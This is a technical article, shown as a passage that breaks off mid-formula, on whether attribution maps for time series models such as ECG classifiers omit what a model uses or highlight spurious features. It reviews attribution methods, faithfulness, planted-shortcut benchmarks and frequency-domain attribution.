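# Whether Attribution Maps of Time Series Models Hide Information or Show Spurious Correlations

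## What an attribution map is and three ways it can mislead

An attribution map gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score that is meant to show how much that part mattered to one of the model's outputs. People usually draw the scores as a heatmap, with warm colours for high scores. A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, and its map has one score for each channel at each time step. A time step is a moment in the series, and a channel is one of the variables measured at that moment (many papers call it a feature). Attribution maps are post-hoc explanations, which means that an analyst computes them after the model is trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, but most neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers and can't be read this way.

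Analysts use these maps to check whether a model works for good reasons. Critics complain that the maps leave out information the model uses, and that they show spurious correlations, which are links between an input pattern and the label that hold in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. The second complaint covers two different faults, and distinguishing them requires an example.

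### A classifier of heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG has twelve leads, each a voltage trace from a different angle. In *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs with cardiologists' labels. Each recording lasts ten seconds. They used 100 measurements per second, so each recording has 1,000 time steps in 12 channels, or 12,000 numbers.

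A classifier of this kind might have a single output between 0 and 1, a score for myocardial infarction (a heart attack). In each beat, the trace shows a small P wave, then the sharp deflections of the QRS complex, then a rounded T wave. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally close to the trace's resting level. When an artery closes and heart muscle begins to die, the ST segment often rises, so a cardiologist who suspects an infarction looks there.

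Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* how a map for this classifier has the same shape as the recording, with 12,000 scores that locate the relevant signal in time and by lead. One use they list is auditing a model before deployment to catch one that relies too heavily on spurious correlations. Strodthoff and colleagues show two maps that are easy to follow. For a recording with an extra heartbeat, the high scores lie on the extra beat in every lead. For a patient with a pacemaker, they lie on the thin spikes that the device adds just before each QRS complex.

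### Four ways of computing the scores

Here $x$ is the recording, $x_{i,t}$ is the voltage in channel $i$ at time step $t$, $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, and $R_{i,t}$ is the score of the point $x_{i,t}$.

The cheapest method takes the gradient of the output:

$$R_{i,t} = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

The gradient for one voltage is the rate at which the output changes when that voltage changes slightly and the other 11,999 stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all the scores. But a gradient only describes how the output behaves very close to $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even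 though only $x$ could have raised the output. The heart classifier can have the same problem when its output is close to 1 and small changes to the input no longer affect it.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gets around the plateau by looking at the whole way up. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of signal, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual recording, collecting gradients along the path:

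$$R_{i,t} = (x_{i,t} - x'_{i,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, because adding up the gradient along a path gives the total change between its ends. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for the recording and 0.1 for the baseline, the 12,000 scores sum to 0.8. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance from the baseline is 2, so multiplying them gives the input its full score of 1.

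Changing the baseline can change the scores substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1. The model and its prediction are the same both times, and each map is correct for its baseline.

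Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The inputs arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the average change in output that its arrival causes:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, the single index $i$ now stands for one channel at one time step, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. These scores also add up, in this case to the difference between the output with all inputs present and the output with none. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. With 12,000 inputs, the analyst has to sample random orders or treat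 each stretch of the recording as a single input.

The analyst must also decide what "absent" means. They can replace a missing voltage with a fixed value, a value from another recording, or a value that fits the rest of the trace. These choices give different scores when inputs depend on one another, as nearly all inputs in a heart recording do.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as an example, with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input one half because it averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from zero to their actual values, and the input changed second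 always raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Occlusion is the most direct of the four families. Cover a stretch $p$ of the input with a reference value and record the drop:

$$R_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

If flattening the ST segments in one lead lowers the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.6, those segments score 0.3. This difference is the one term of the Shapley sum in which everything else is present, and occlusion scores need not add up to any fixed total. Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, but it does need a replacement value, which is often crude. For example, the review *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* describes a study by Bleijendaal and colleagues that set the covered stretch to zero.

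Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. How much a time point mattered can only be stated relative to some reference.

### Why a series is harder to read than a picture

A heatmap over a photograph lets people catch some errors at a glance. The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises horses by a copyright watermark. The heatmap highlights the watermark, which anyone can see is not part of the horse. The manifesto argues that the "interpretation gap" is much larger for a series with many channels. Hardly anyone can look at 40 milliseconds of one lead and tell whether they should matter. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes that researchers studying such series cannot rely on human perception,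 as they can when they lay a map over an image or highlight words in a sentence.

*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews the ways of drawing these maps and judges heatmaps on time series to be hard to interpret even for experts. One difficulty is that a high score can be right next to a score near zero, although one would expect a model to have learned patterns that extend over time. Cardiologists also have no expectation to compare a map with when the model detects something they cannot see. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews networks of this kind, which infer a weak pumping function from recordings in which a human reader cannot find it.

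Neighbouring time steps in an ECG are also strongly correlated. Outside the steep QRS complex, each voltage is a good predictor of the next, and all twelve leads record the same beat. An attribution map can therefore assign the importance of a single wave to any of several time steps or leads. Methods that replace one time step on its own create a jagged spike that a heart would not produce, and the model's response to that spike may have little to do with its behaviour on real recordings.

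A baseline of zero can also mislead. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because it signifies the absence of objects. In a heart recording, zero volts is often informative. A healthy ST segment lies near zero, and its flatness is evidence against many infarctions. With a baseline of all zeros, the factor $(x_{i,t} - x'_{i,t})$ in the formula for Integrated Gradients is zero wherever the voltage is zero, so those points score exactly zero however much the classifier depends on them. Occlusion with zeros misses the same points, since replacing zero with zero changes nothing. Schlegel and Keim acknowledge that a value without information is difficult to define for a time series. In an earlier evaluation, Schlegel and colleagues tried zero, the mean and the inverse.

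Averaging makes the maps easier to read. Wagner and colleagues cut a window around each heartbeat, from 300 milliseconds before the peak of the QRS complex to 500 milliseconds after it, and combine the scores across beats and patients. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) averages scores by class, lead and beat. But averaging weakens anything that isn't synchronized with the heartbeat, and the window can exclude it, which often affects faults of the recording equipment.

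### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who cannot check a map by eye are tempted to trust one that looks sensible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties that much of the literature conflates. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, which for a map means how well the scores match what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct.

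Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that the worst combination is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. They argue against asking people to rate faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human labels fail for a similar reason. A cardiologist who marks the important parts of a recording records what a model should use, which may differ from what this model uses.

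Better decisions by users also don't prove that an attribution map reflects the model's reasoning. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make fewer mistakes, even though none of the heatmaps had anything to do with how the model reasoned.

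Some published cardiology studies treat a plausible map as evidence of a faithful one. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* describes a network that classifies fast atrial rhythms by their mechanism. The study presents saliency maps (gradient-type maps) as a way to ensure that a model does not use unexpected features. Its own maps mark the atrial activity, where a specialist would look, and the study takes this as grounds for greater confidence in clinical use. That confidence is justified only if the maps are faithful, and marking the expected place does not establish that they are. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) object to assuming that explanations which "look right" are also trustworthy. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians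 often regard such maps as reassurance after the fact and seldom change what they do because of them.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

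### Omission, false highlight and a shortcut mapped correctly

Suppose the heart classifier's training recordings came from two hospitals, and one of them, a specialist cardiac centre, supplied most of the infarctions. The recorder at that centre added a brief jolt to the first tenth of a second of every file and, because of a badly chosen filter, slightly raised the ST segment. Neither mark has anything to do with the patient. This example is invented but plausible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists medical image models that exploited the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the make of an MRI scanner, or a surgeon's pen marks on the skin, and it notes that networks can also pick up cues that people do not see.

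*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls an input feature relevant if it serves to solve the task in the intended way, and calls a correlation between the label and any other feature spurious. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The jolt is therefore spuriously correlated with infarction in the data whether or not the classifier uses it, and it leads to a shortcut only if the classifier does.

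Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Pacemaker spikes are the right evidence for the label "pacemaker" but would be spurious for the label "infarction". The correlation between the spikes and infarction may well exist outside the dataset, since people with pacemakers tend to have other heart trouble. The jolt, however, correlates with the label because of how the hospitals collected the data, and that correlation would disappear if both used the same recorder.

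Suppose the classifier has learned to use the jolt, but the map leaves the first tenth of a second blank and puts its high scores on the ST segments. This is an omission, because the map does not show something the model uses. The cardiologist concludes that the model uses the right part of the beat and approves it. The model then fails at the next hospital, where the recorders leave no jolt.

Suppose instead that the classifier does not use the jolt, so cutting it out of any recording does not change the output. If the map still marks the jolt, that mark is a false highlight, which means it marks something the model does not use. An engineer may then reject a sound classifier or spend a month cleaning data that did no harm. False highlights can also fall on medically relevant features. If a map marks the P wave but the classifier does not use P waves, readers may wrongly think that the classifier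 relies on medically relevant evidence.

In the remaining case, the classifier has learned to recognise the lift that the filter gives to the ST segment. The map correctly marks the ST segments, because the classifier's evidence lies there. The cardiologist remembers the textbook sign and concludes that the model recognises dying heart muscle. The map is faithful, but the model relies on an artefact of the filter, and the cardiologist has misinterpreted why the marked segments matter to it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* observes that attribution maps only indicate where the relevant information is, and that people have to supply the meaning. A more faithful map would not have helped, because one score per point cannot distinguish a segment raised by injury from one raised by a filter.

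This is why the sentence "the map shows a spurious correlation" is ambiguous. When the jolt has a high score, the sentence may mean that the classifier uses the jolt and the map has revealed this. In that case the map is right, and the classifier needs retraining on better data. The sentence may also mean that the classifier ignores the jolt and the attribution method alone produced the score. In that case the map is wrong, and the classifier needs no repair. The map looks the same either way. When Sundararajan and colleagues tried to evaluate attribution methods, they found it hard to separate the model's errors from the method's, so they started from axioms. Integrated Gradients satisfies an axiom that an input scores zero if the function does not depend on it at all. This safeguard is real but narrow, since a trained network usually depends at least slightly on most of its inputs.

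A model can be said to "use" a pattern if altering the pattern, with everything else left in place, changes the output appreciably. The alteration has to be specified, because different alterations can give different answers. In the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the values 1 and 3, raising the second input to 4 leaves the output at 1, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0. A model can also use an input that is unrelated to the label, called a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another input. A map that marks the suppressor variable is then faithful.

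The first questions about any map are therefore whether the model ignores the patterns the map leaves blank and whether it uses the patterns the map marks. If the model does use a marked pattern, the next question is whether that pattern belongs to the task, which has to be answered from cardiology and knowledge of how the hospitals made their recordings. Answering the first two questions requires knowing what the model uses without relying on the map, so some researchers plant a shortcut in the training data themselves.

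## The planted-shortcut tests of Zhou and colleagues

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Julie Shah worked out how to plant a shortcut so that a model cannot score well without using it. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. Its opening example resembles the two hospitals above, but instead of the jolt, the shortcut is a timestamp that a cancer centre prints in the corner of its X-rays.

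An engineer who knows about the timestamp can compare the model's outputs with and without it. Attribution maps are meant for artefacts that nobody has thought of, but nobody can check whether a map has missed an artefact they don't know about. If the map shows nothing suspicious, the model may be sound or the map may have missed something, and there is no way to tell which from natural data.

Researchers had planted features in data before Zhou and colleagues did. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, then trained one classifier to name the objects and another to name the scenes. They could tell that the dog mattered more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, but not how much it mattered to either. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues used pictures of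 dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Their model was accurate on backgrounds alone, so they argued that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right, because a model does not have to use a planted feature while the original features still work.

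### Forcing a model to use a mark

Zhou and colleagues therefore spoil the old clues first. Take photographs of two bird species, one labelled positive and the other negative. For each photograph, keep the label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. This step is called label reassignment. On average, a classifier that relies only on the bird can now be right at most this often:

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

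With $r = 0.8$, a classifier that recognises every bird is right 80% of the time. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so knowing the species doesn't help predict them. For more than two classes, a table gives the probability of each new label for each old one, and the bound is the largest entry in the table.

The next step is to alter each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive photograph and leaving the negative ones alone. The watermark now predicts the label perfectly, so 100% accuracy is possible again. A trained model that scores above $p^*$ must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the picture could have raised its accuracy that far. The only other explanation is luck. If a model's expected accuracy is at most $p^*$, its chance of getting a fraction $p$ or more of $N$ test images right is at most

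$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \mathrm{Binom}(n; N, p^*)$$

With coin-toss labels and 200 test photographs, the chance of reaching 95% is less than one in $10^{43}$.

The map should then put its scores where the mark is, or where it would have been. The effective region of a manipulation is the set of pixels that it changes. The joint effective region, written $\phi_\cup$, combines the regions of all the manipulations in the dataset. It includes them all because the absence of a mark is also evidence. Suppose that positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model can classify a negative image correctly because its top edge has no watermark, and a faithful map then highlights the top edge. A researcher who accepted only the bottom edge would reject that map. Zhou and colleagues criticise both earlier tests for often overlooking this.

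Their measure is the share of attribution, Attr%. For a set of pixels $F$ in an image of $D$ pixels, where pixel $i$ has the score $s_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

If the labels are coin tosses and the model is nearly perfect, Zhou and colleagues expect the joint effective region to receive close to 100% of the attribution, whatever its size. A map of random scores would give a region that covers 40% of the image only about 40%. They also expect a feature that carries no information about the label, such as a white border added to randomly chosen images, to receive a share that falls towards zero as the model becomes more accurate.

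### Five methods on bird photographs

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and set aside 100 per species for testing. They paired species that a classifier easily confuses, such as two kinds of tern, to imitate a hard task that an artefact makes easy. They trained 100 networks of a standard design, ResNet-34, from scratch. For each network, they used a random pair of species and one of five manipulations: blurring the outer part of the picture, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, replacing pixels in a stripe with random ones, or adding a watermark that reads "IMG" and four digits. They labelled each image positive or negative at random, with equal probability, and manipulated only the positive images. In 70% of the runs the network exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers computed maps for those networks.

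Zhou and colleagues compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the responses of the network's convolutional filters. LIME divides the image into patches and fits a linear model to how the output changes when some patches are hidden. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and they used a gradient-based version of it.

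None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on the manipulated regions, which covered an average of 40% of the image. That is well above what random scores would achieve, but the other 31% fell on pixels that carry no information about the label. SHAP's success also depended strongly on the type of manipulation. According to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, most of the methods barely matched a random map, and some did worse in certain cases.

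The researchers also computed maps at intermediate stages of training. As a network's accuracy rises above chance, its reliance on the mark has to rise too, so Attr% should increase. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this increase clearly. For the other combinations, the trend was slight or noisy.

In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues kept the mark's region the same but varied its visibility, such as by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. If the model relies on a faint mark as much as on a bold one, the map should show both equally well. SHAP gave more attribution to larger watermarks, and no other combination had a consistent trend. SHAP's pattern makes it less helpful to an auditor, who can see a large watermark in the pictures but needs the map to find a faint one.

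The maps were often better at showing a watermark than at showing that one was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark as an object and answers negative by default when it finds none. Methods such as LIME have a further difficulty, because covering a watermark removes it but covering an empty patch does not create one. In the heart example, a classifier might report no infarction because the jolt is absent. A map with the same weakness would leave the first tenth of a second blank, even though the answer depends on it.

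A last set of 120 runs made the labels less random by raising $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1.0. Above 0.5 the bird carries some information, so the mark no longer deserves all the credit. The researchers used Shapley values to set a minimum. They treated the marked region $M$ and the rest of the image $O$ as two players, with accuracy as the payoff. If $a(\cdot)$ is the accuracy that the model could reach with only the named parts available, the region's value is

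$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

For a model with accuracy $p$, $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $a(M) = a(M \cup O) = p$, while $a(O)$ is at most $r$. Dividing $v(M)$ by the total gain, $p - 0.5$, gives a minimum share for the region of $(2p - r - 0.5)/(2p - 1)$. For a perfect model this is $1.5 - r$, so with $r = 0.8$ the region should receive at least 70%. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The gradient stayed near the predicted range only for images that contained the watermark. With the other manipulations, even SHAP did not follow the pattern. The comparison is loose, however, because the minimum comes from dividing up accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up the output for a single image.

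### Attention and rationales in beer reviews

The text experiments used 12,000 beer reviews, labeled positive or negative at random. Zhou and colleagues changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. Their first network computes a vector for each word and takes a weighted average of the vectors. The weights are called attention, and people often treat them as a map of which words mattered. The network was over 97% accurate, but articles, which made up 7.9% of all words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

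In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The researchers created look-alikes in the other half by changing every article there to the same randomly chosen one. They trained each model 11 times. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, so the same training procedure could produce a clear map in one run and a useless one in the next. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the look-alikes about 12.6%, although each group made up only about 4% of the words.

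The network processes each review in both directions before it assigns attention, so the vector for "beer" in "the beer" can already contain information about "the". Low attention on the articles therefore does not prove that the weighted average left their information out, but it does show that a person cannot rely on the weights to tell which words' information the average includes.

Rationale models select some of the words and pass only those to a classifier, so the prediction can't depend on any others. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other with a continuous approximation. Without look-alikes, both selected the articles almost perfectly, except that one setting of the continuous version tended to pick the first few words of a review. With look-alikes, nearly all the selected words were articles, but the models included some uninformative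 ones and missed some that decided the label. The reinforcement-learning version did this more. If the classifier ignores the uninformative articles, they are false highlights in a model designed to be readable.

### What high accuracy proves

A score above the bound proves that the model uses the joint effective region, but expecting 100% of the attribution to fall there assumes that the model uses nothing else, which the score does not prove. When the shortcut is a darkened centre, for example, a network may do better by comparing the centre with the edges, because some photographs are naturally dark. The edges are then suppressor variables, and a faithful map could mark them. This objection has little force for watermarks, which a network can recognise without the rest of the picture.

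Accuracy also measures only whether answers are right or wrong. If a change to the bird's wing moves the output from 0.97 to 0.99, the answer stays the same, but the output still depends on the wing, and a gradient correctly reflects this. Some of the 31% that SHAP placed outside the region may therefore be faithful. A map is much less likely to be faithful if it gives the region no more than its share of the area, when the model could do no better than chance without that region.

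Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *AttributionLab*: a perfectly accurate model may use only some of the planted features. They trained a network on two images, one per class, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it was still perfect on the ones near the edge but at chance on the central ones. A test that counted both objects as ground truth would have penalised a correct map for leaving out the central one. The experiment is tiny, but the same problem arises whenever either of two clues is enough to identify the class. The problem matters less for Attr%, which adds up the scores in the whole region and does not require every pixel to have one. If a network recognises the watermark by the letter G alone, a map that marks only the G still scores 100%.

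The solution in *AttributionLab* is to set the network's weights by hand. The task is to name the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. One part of the network detects a particular colour from a pixel's red, green and blue values:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Each $I$ is 1 if its value matches the target colour and 0 otherwise, so $C$ is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the detected pixels. One such network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its designers know that every pixel in the patches counts equally. A method that fails on this network is not reliable for all networks of this type, but Zhang and colleagues stress that passing does not show that the method works on other networks.

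The results often depended on the settings. Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey. LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but did not reliably show whether they raised or lowered the output. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP with default settings, so better settings might have improved some of the two methods' low scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built networks do not fully resemble trained ones. The networks also covered only image tasks.

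Researchers still infer what a network relies on from its accuracy. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed geometric shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Their networks were about 99% accurate on new backgrounds, so the researchers considered it reasonable to assume that the networks relied on the shapes.

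### Artificial marks and natural ones

A natural shortcut may not have a location. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) cites a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner subtly alters every pixel, the joint effective region is the whole image and any map scores 100%. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) acknowledges that real faults do not always resemble planted ones, but defends planting as a basic sanity check. This defence is fair when a method fails, because a method that misses an obvious patch is unlikely to find something subtler, but finding the patch is weaker evidence that the method would find real faults.

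Other planted tests had more mixed results. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, imitated artefacts that occur in real chest X-rays: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanting obstruction. They assessed the maps only on images where the artefact changed the model's answer, so they didn't have to infer from accuracy that the model relied on it. SHAP found the tags extremely well but did poorly on the lines. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, gave the artefact similar scores whether or not the model relied on it. Their main measure is the fraction of the artefact's pixels with scores in the top 10%. It ignores high scores elsewhere, so it is more lenient than Attr%.

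Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted small patches such as a smiley face, each in one of every 3,000 training images, and gave those images a false label. They then tested 16 attribution methods on images with the patches and compared them with a simple edge detector, which does not use the model. Only occlusion consistently located the patches better than the edge detector.

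The most favourable result comes from text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented words to film reviews and online comments so that a word, or the order of two words, determined the label. As a check, they also trained control models on the original data. These scored 50% on new texts with the invented words, while the models trained on the altered data scored almost 100%. When they ranked words by the length of the gradient in BERT, a widely used language model, at least 99% of the top-ranked words were the planted ones in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, an older type of network, this share was only around 50% in six of the nine. When they multiplied the gradient by the input, the share was 100% on single-word shortcuts in the LSTM but never exceeded 59% for BERT. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient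 instead of taking its length reduced the share to below 50%.

The failures that Zhou and colleagues found do not show that attribution maps fail in general, and a method that works on one network may not work on another. All their experiments used photographs and reviews, not time series. In an appendix, they describe the extension to time series as straightforward, but evidence from shortcuts planted in time series has to come from other studies.

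### Rehearsing the explanation method

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to "dry run" their explanation methods before analysing the real model. In a dry run, developers train a model that must use a known feature, then check whether the planned method highlights it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a trial of this kind for a new method that traces a prediction to parts of the training images. The researchers added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog training images, in 17 steps. As the percentage rose, more of the highest scores fell inside the patch. Varying the percentage lets developers see whether the map responds to the shortcut's strength, which they could not learn from a single model.

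To rehearse the test for the heart classifier, the engineers could first replace the infarction labels with coin tosses and add the jolt to every recording whose new label is positive. They would train a network of the same design as the real one and confirm that it scores well above 50% on new recordings. They would then check whether the maps mark the first tenth of a second, both in recordings with the jolt and in those without it. Because the results of Bastings and colleagues varied with the type of shortcut, the engineers should repeat the test with a different shortcut, such as a slight lift of the ST segment.

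## How a map can hide what the model uses

The rehearsal suits the jolt because the jolt occupies the first ten time steps of every recording. Many other patterns in time series, such as a frequency, a trend or a shift in the average level, extend over the whole recording. An attribution map can hide these patterns even when every score is correct.

### A pattern spread over many time steps

A model might output 1 for a single-channel series of 100 time steps, with half of that output coming from a single tall spike and half from a wave that runs through all 100 steps. A method whose scores add up to the output gives 0.5 to the spike and 0.5 to the wave, but the wave's score is spread over 100 steps, so each gets 0.005 on average. Heatmaps usually show the highest score in the strongest colour, so the wave's steps have about 1% of the spike's intensity and the reader sees only the spike.

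Adding up the scores outside the spike recovers the missing half but does not show what the model detected there. Suppose the model detects the wave by multiplying the series by a matching template, step by step, and adding the products. With a baseline of zero, the scores are proportional to the square of the wave, so they are about 0.01 at each crest and trough and 0 midway between them. Stretching the colour scale would reveal two stripes per cycle, but a model that only detects high and low points could produce the same stripes. *FreqLens* (2026) notes more generally that gradient methods score individual time steps and cannot directly identify periodic patterns. Occlusion has the same problem, because covering one step of the wave lowers the output by at most 0.01.

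Each point's score is even smaller in longer recordings. If the recorder at the cardiac centre left a faint hum in all twelve leads instead of a jolt, and the hum supplied 0.5 of the heart classifier's output, 12,000 points would share that amount, at about 0.00004 each.

In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested how attribution methods perform on such patterns, which they call latent features. They generated series from one or ten sine waves plus noise. In four experiments, the label depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive stretch that took up a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the main wave's frequency, amplitude or phase (how far the wave is shifted along the time axis). They applied Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*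 (2017), compares the network's response to the input with its response to a reference input and passes the difference back through the layers.

The methods failed systematically when the label depended on a latent feature such as frequency or phase. Some of the networks had certainly learned these features. A convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, was 96% accurate on both, and nothing else in the series separated the classes. But the LSTM was only 52% accurate on phase, so an uninformative phase map for it is not evidence against the attribution method. Schröder and colleagues also found the problem in real vibration recordings of machine bearings.

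They advise looking at several maps first. If the maps highlight only one segment, the model has probably learned a shapelet. If the maps make no sense, they suggest comparing the series with a similar one from the other class, which revealed differences in amplitude and phase. This rule of thumb would fail on the spike and the wave, because that map looks clear and the analyst has no reason to make the comparison.

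Their earlier workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, stated that no existing post-hoc method could highlight latent information. In the same year, other researchers published a method that could.

### Placing an inverse transform before the model

The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves and lists the amplitude and phase of each. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and returns the original series exactly. An analyst can therefore put the inverse transform in front of a trained model as an extra layer with fixed weights. If $T$ is the transform and $f$ the model, the extended model is

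$$g(z) = f\big(T^{-1}(z)\big), \qquad g\big(T(x)\big) = f(x)$$

The new model $g$ takes a list of frequencies as input, produces the same output as $f$, and needs no retraining. Any attribution method that works on $f$ also works on $g$, but each score then belongs to a frequency. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) uses this construction as a general wrapper for existing methods.

In the example, setting the wave's frequency component to zero removes the wave from all 100 steps at once, and the output drops from 1 to about 0.5. But the frequency map hides the spike, as the earlier map hid the wave, because a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts and its half of the output is spread over 100 frequencies.

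Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, combine the inverse transform with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit of the network divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Ordinary LRP stops at the time steps. Their version, DFT-LRP, named after the discrete Fourier transform, goes one layer further. If frequency $k$ has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, it contributes

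$$c_{k,n} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)$$

to the value $x_n$ at time step $n$, and the contributions of all frequencies add up to $x_n$. The frequency's score is then

$$R_k = \sum_{n} \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}\, R_n$$

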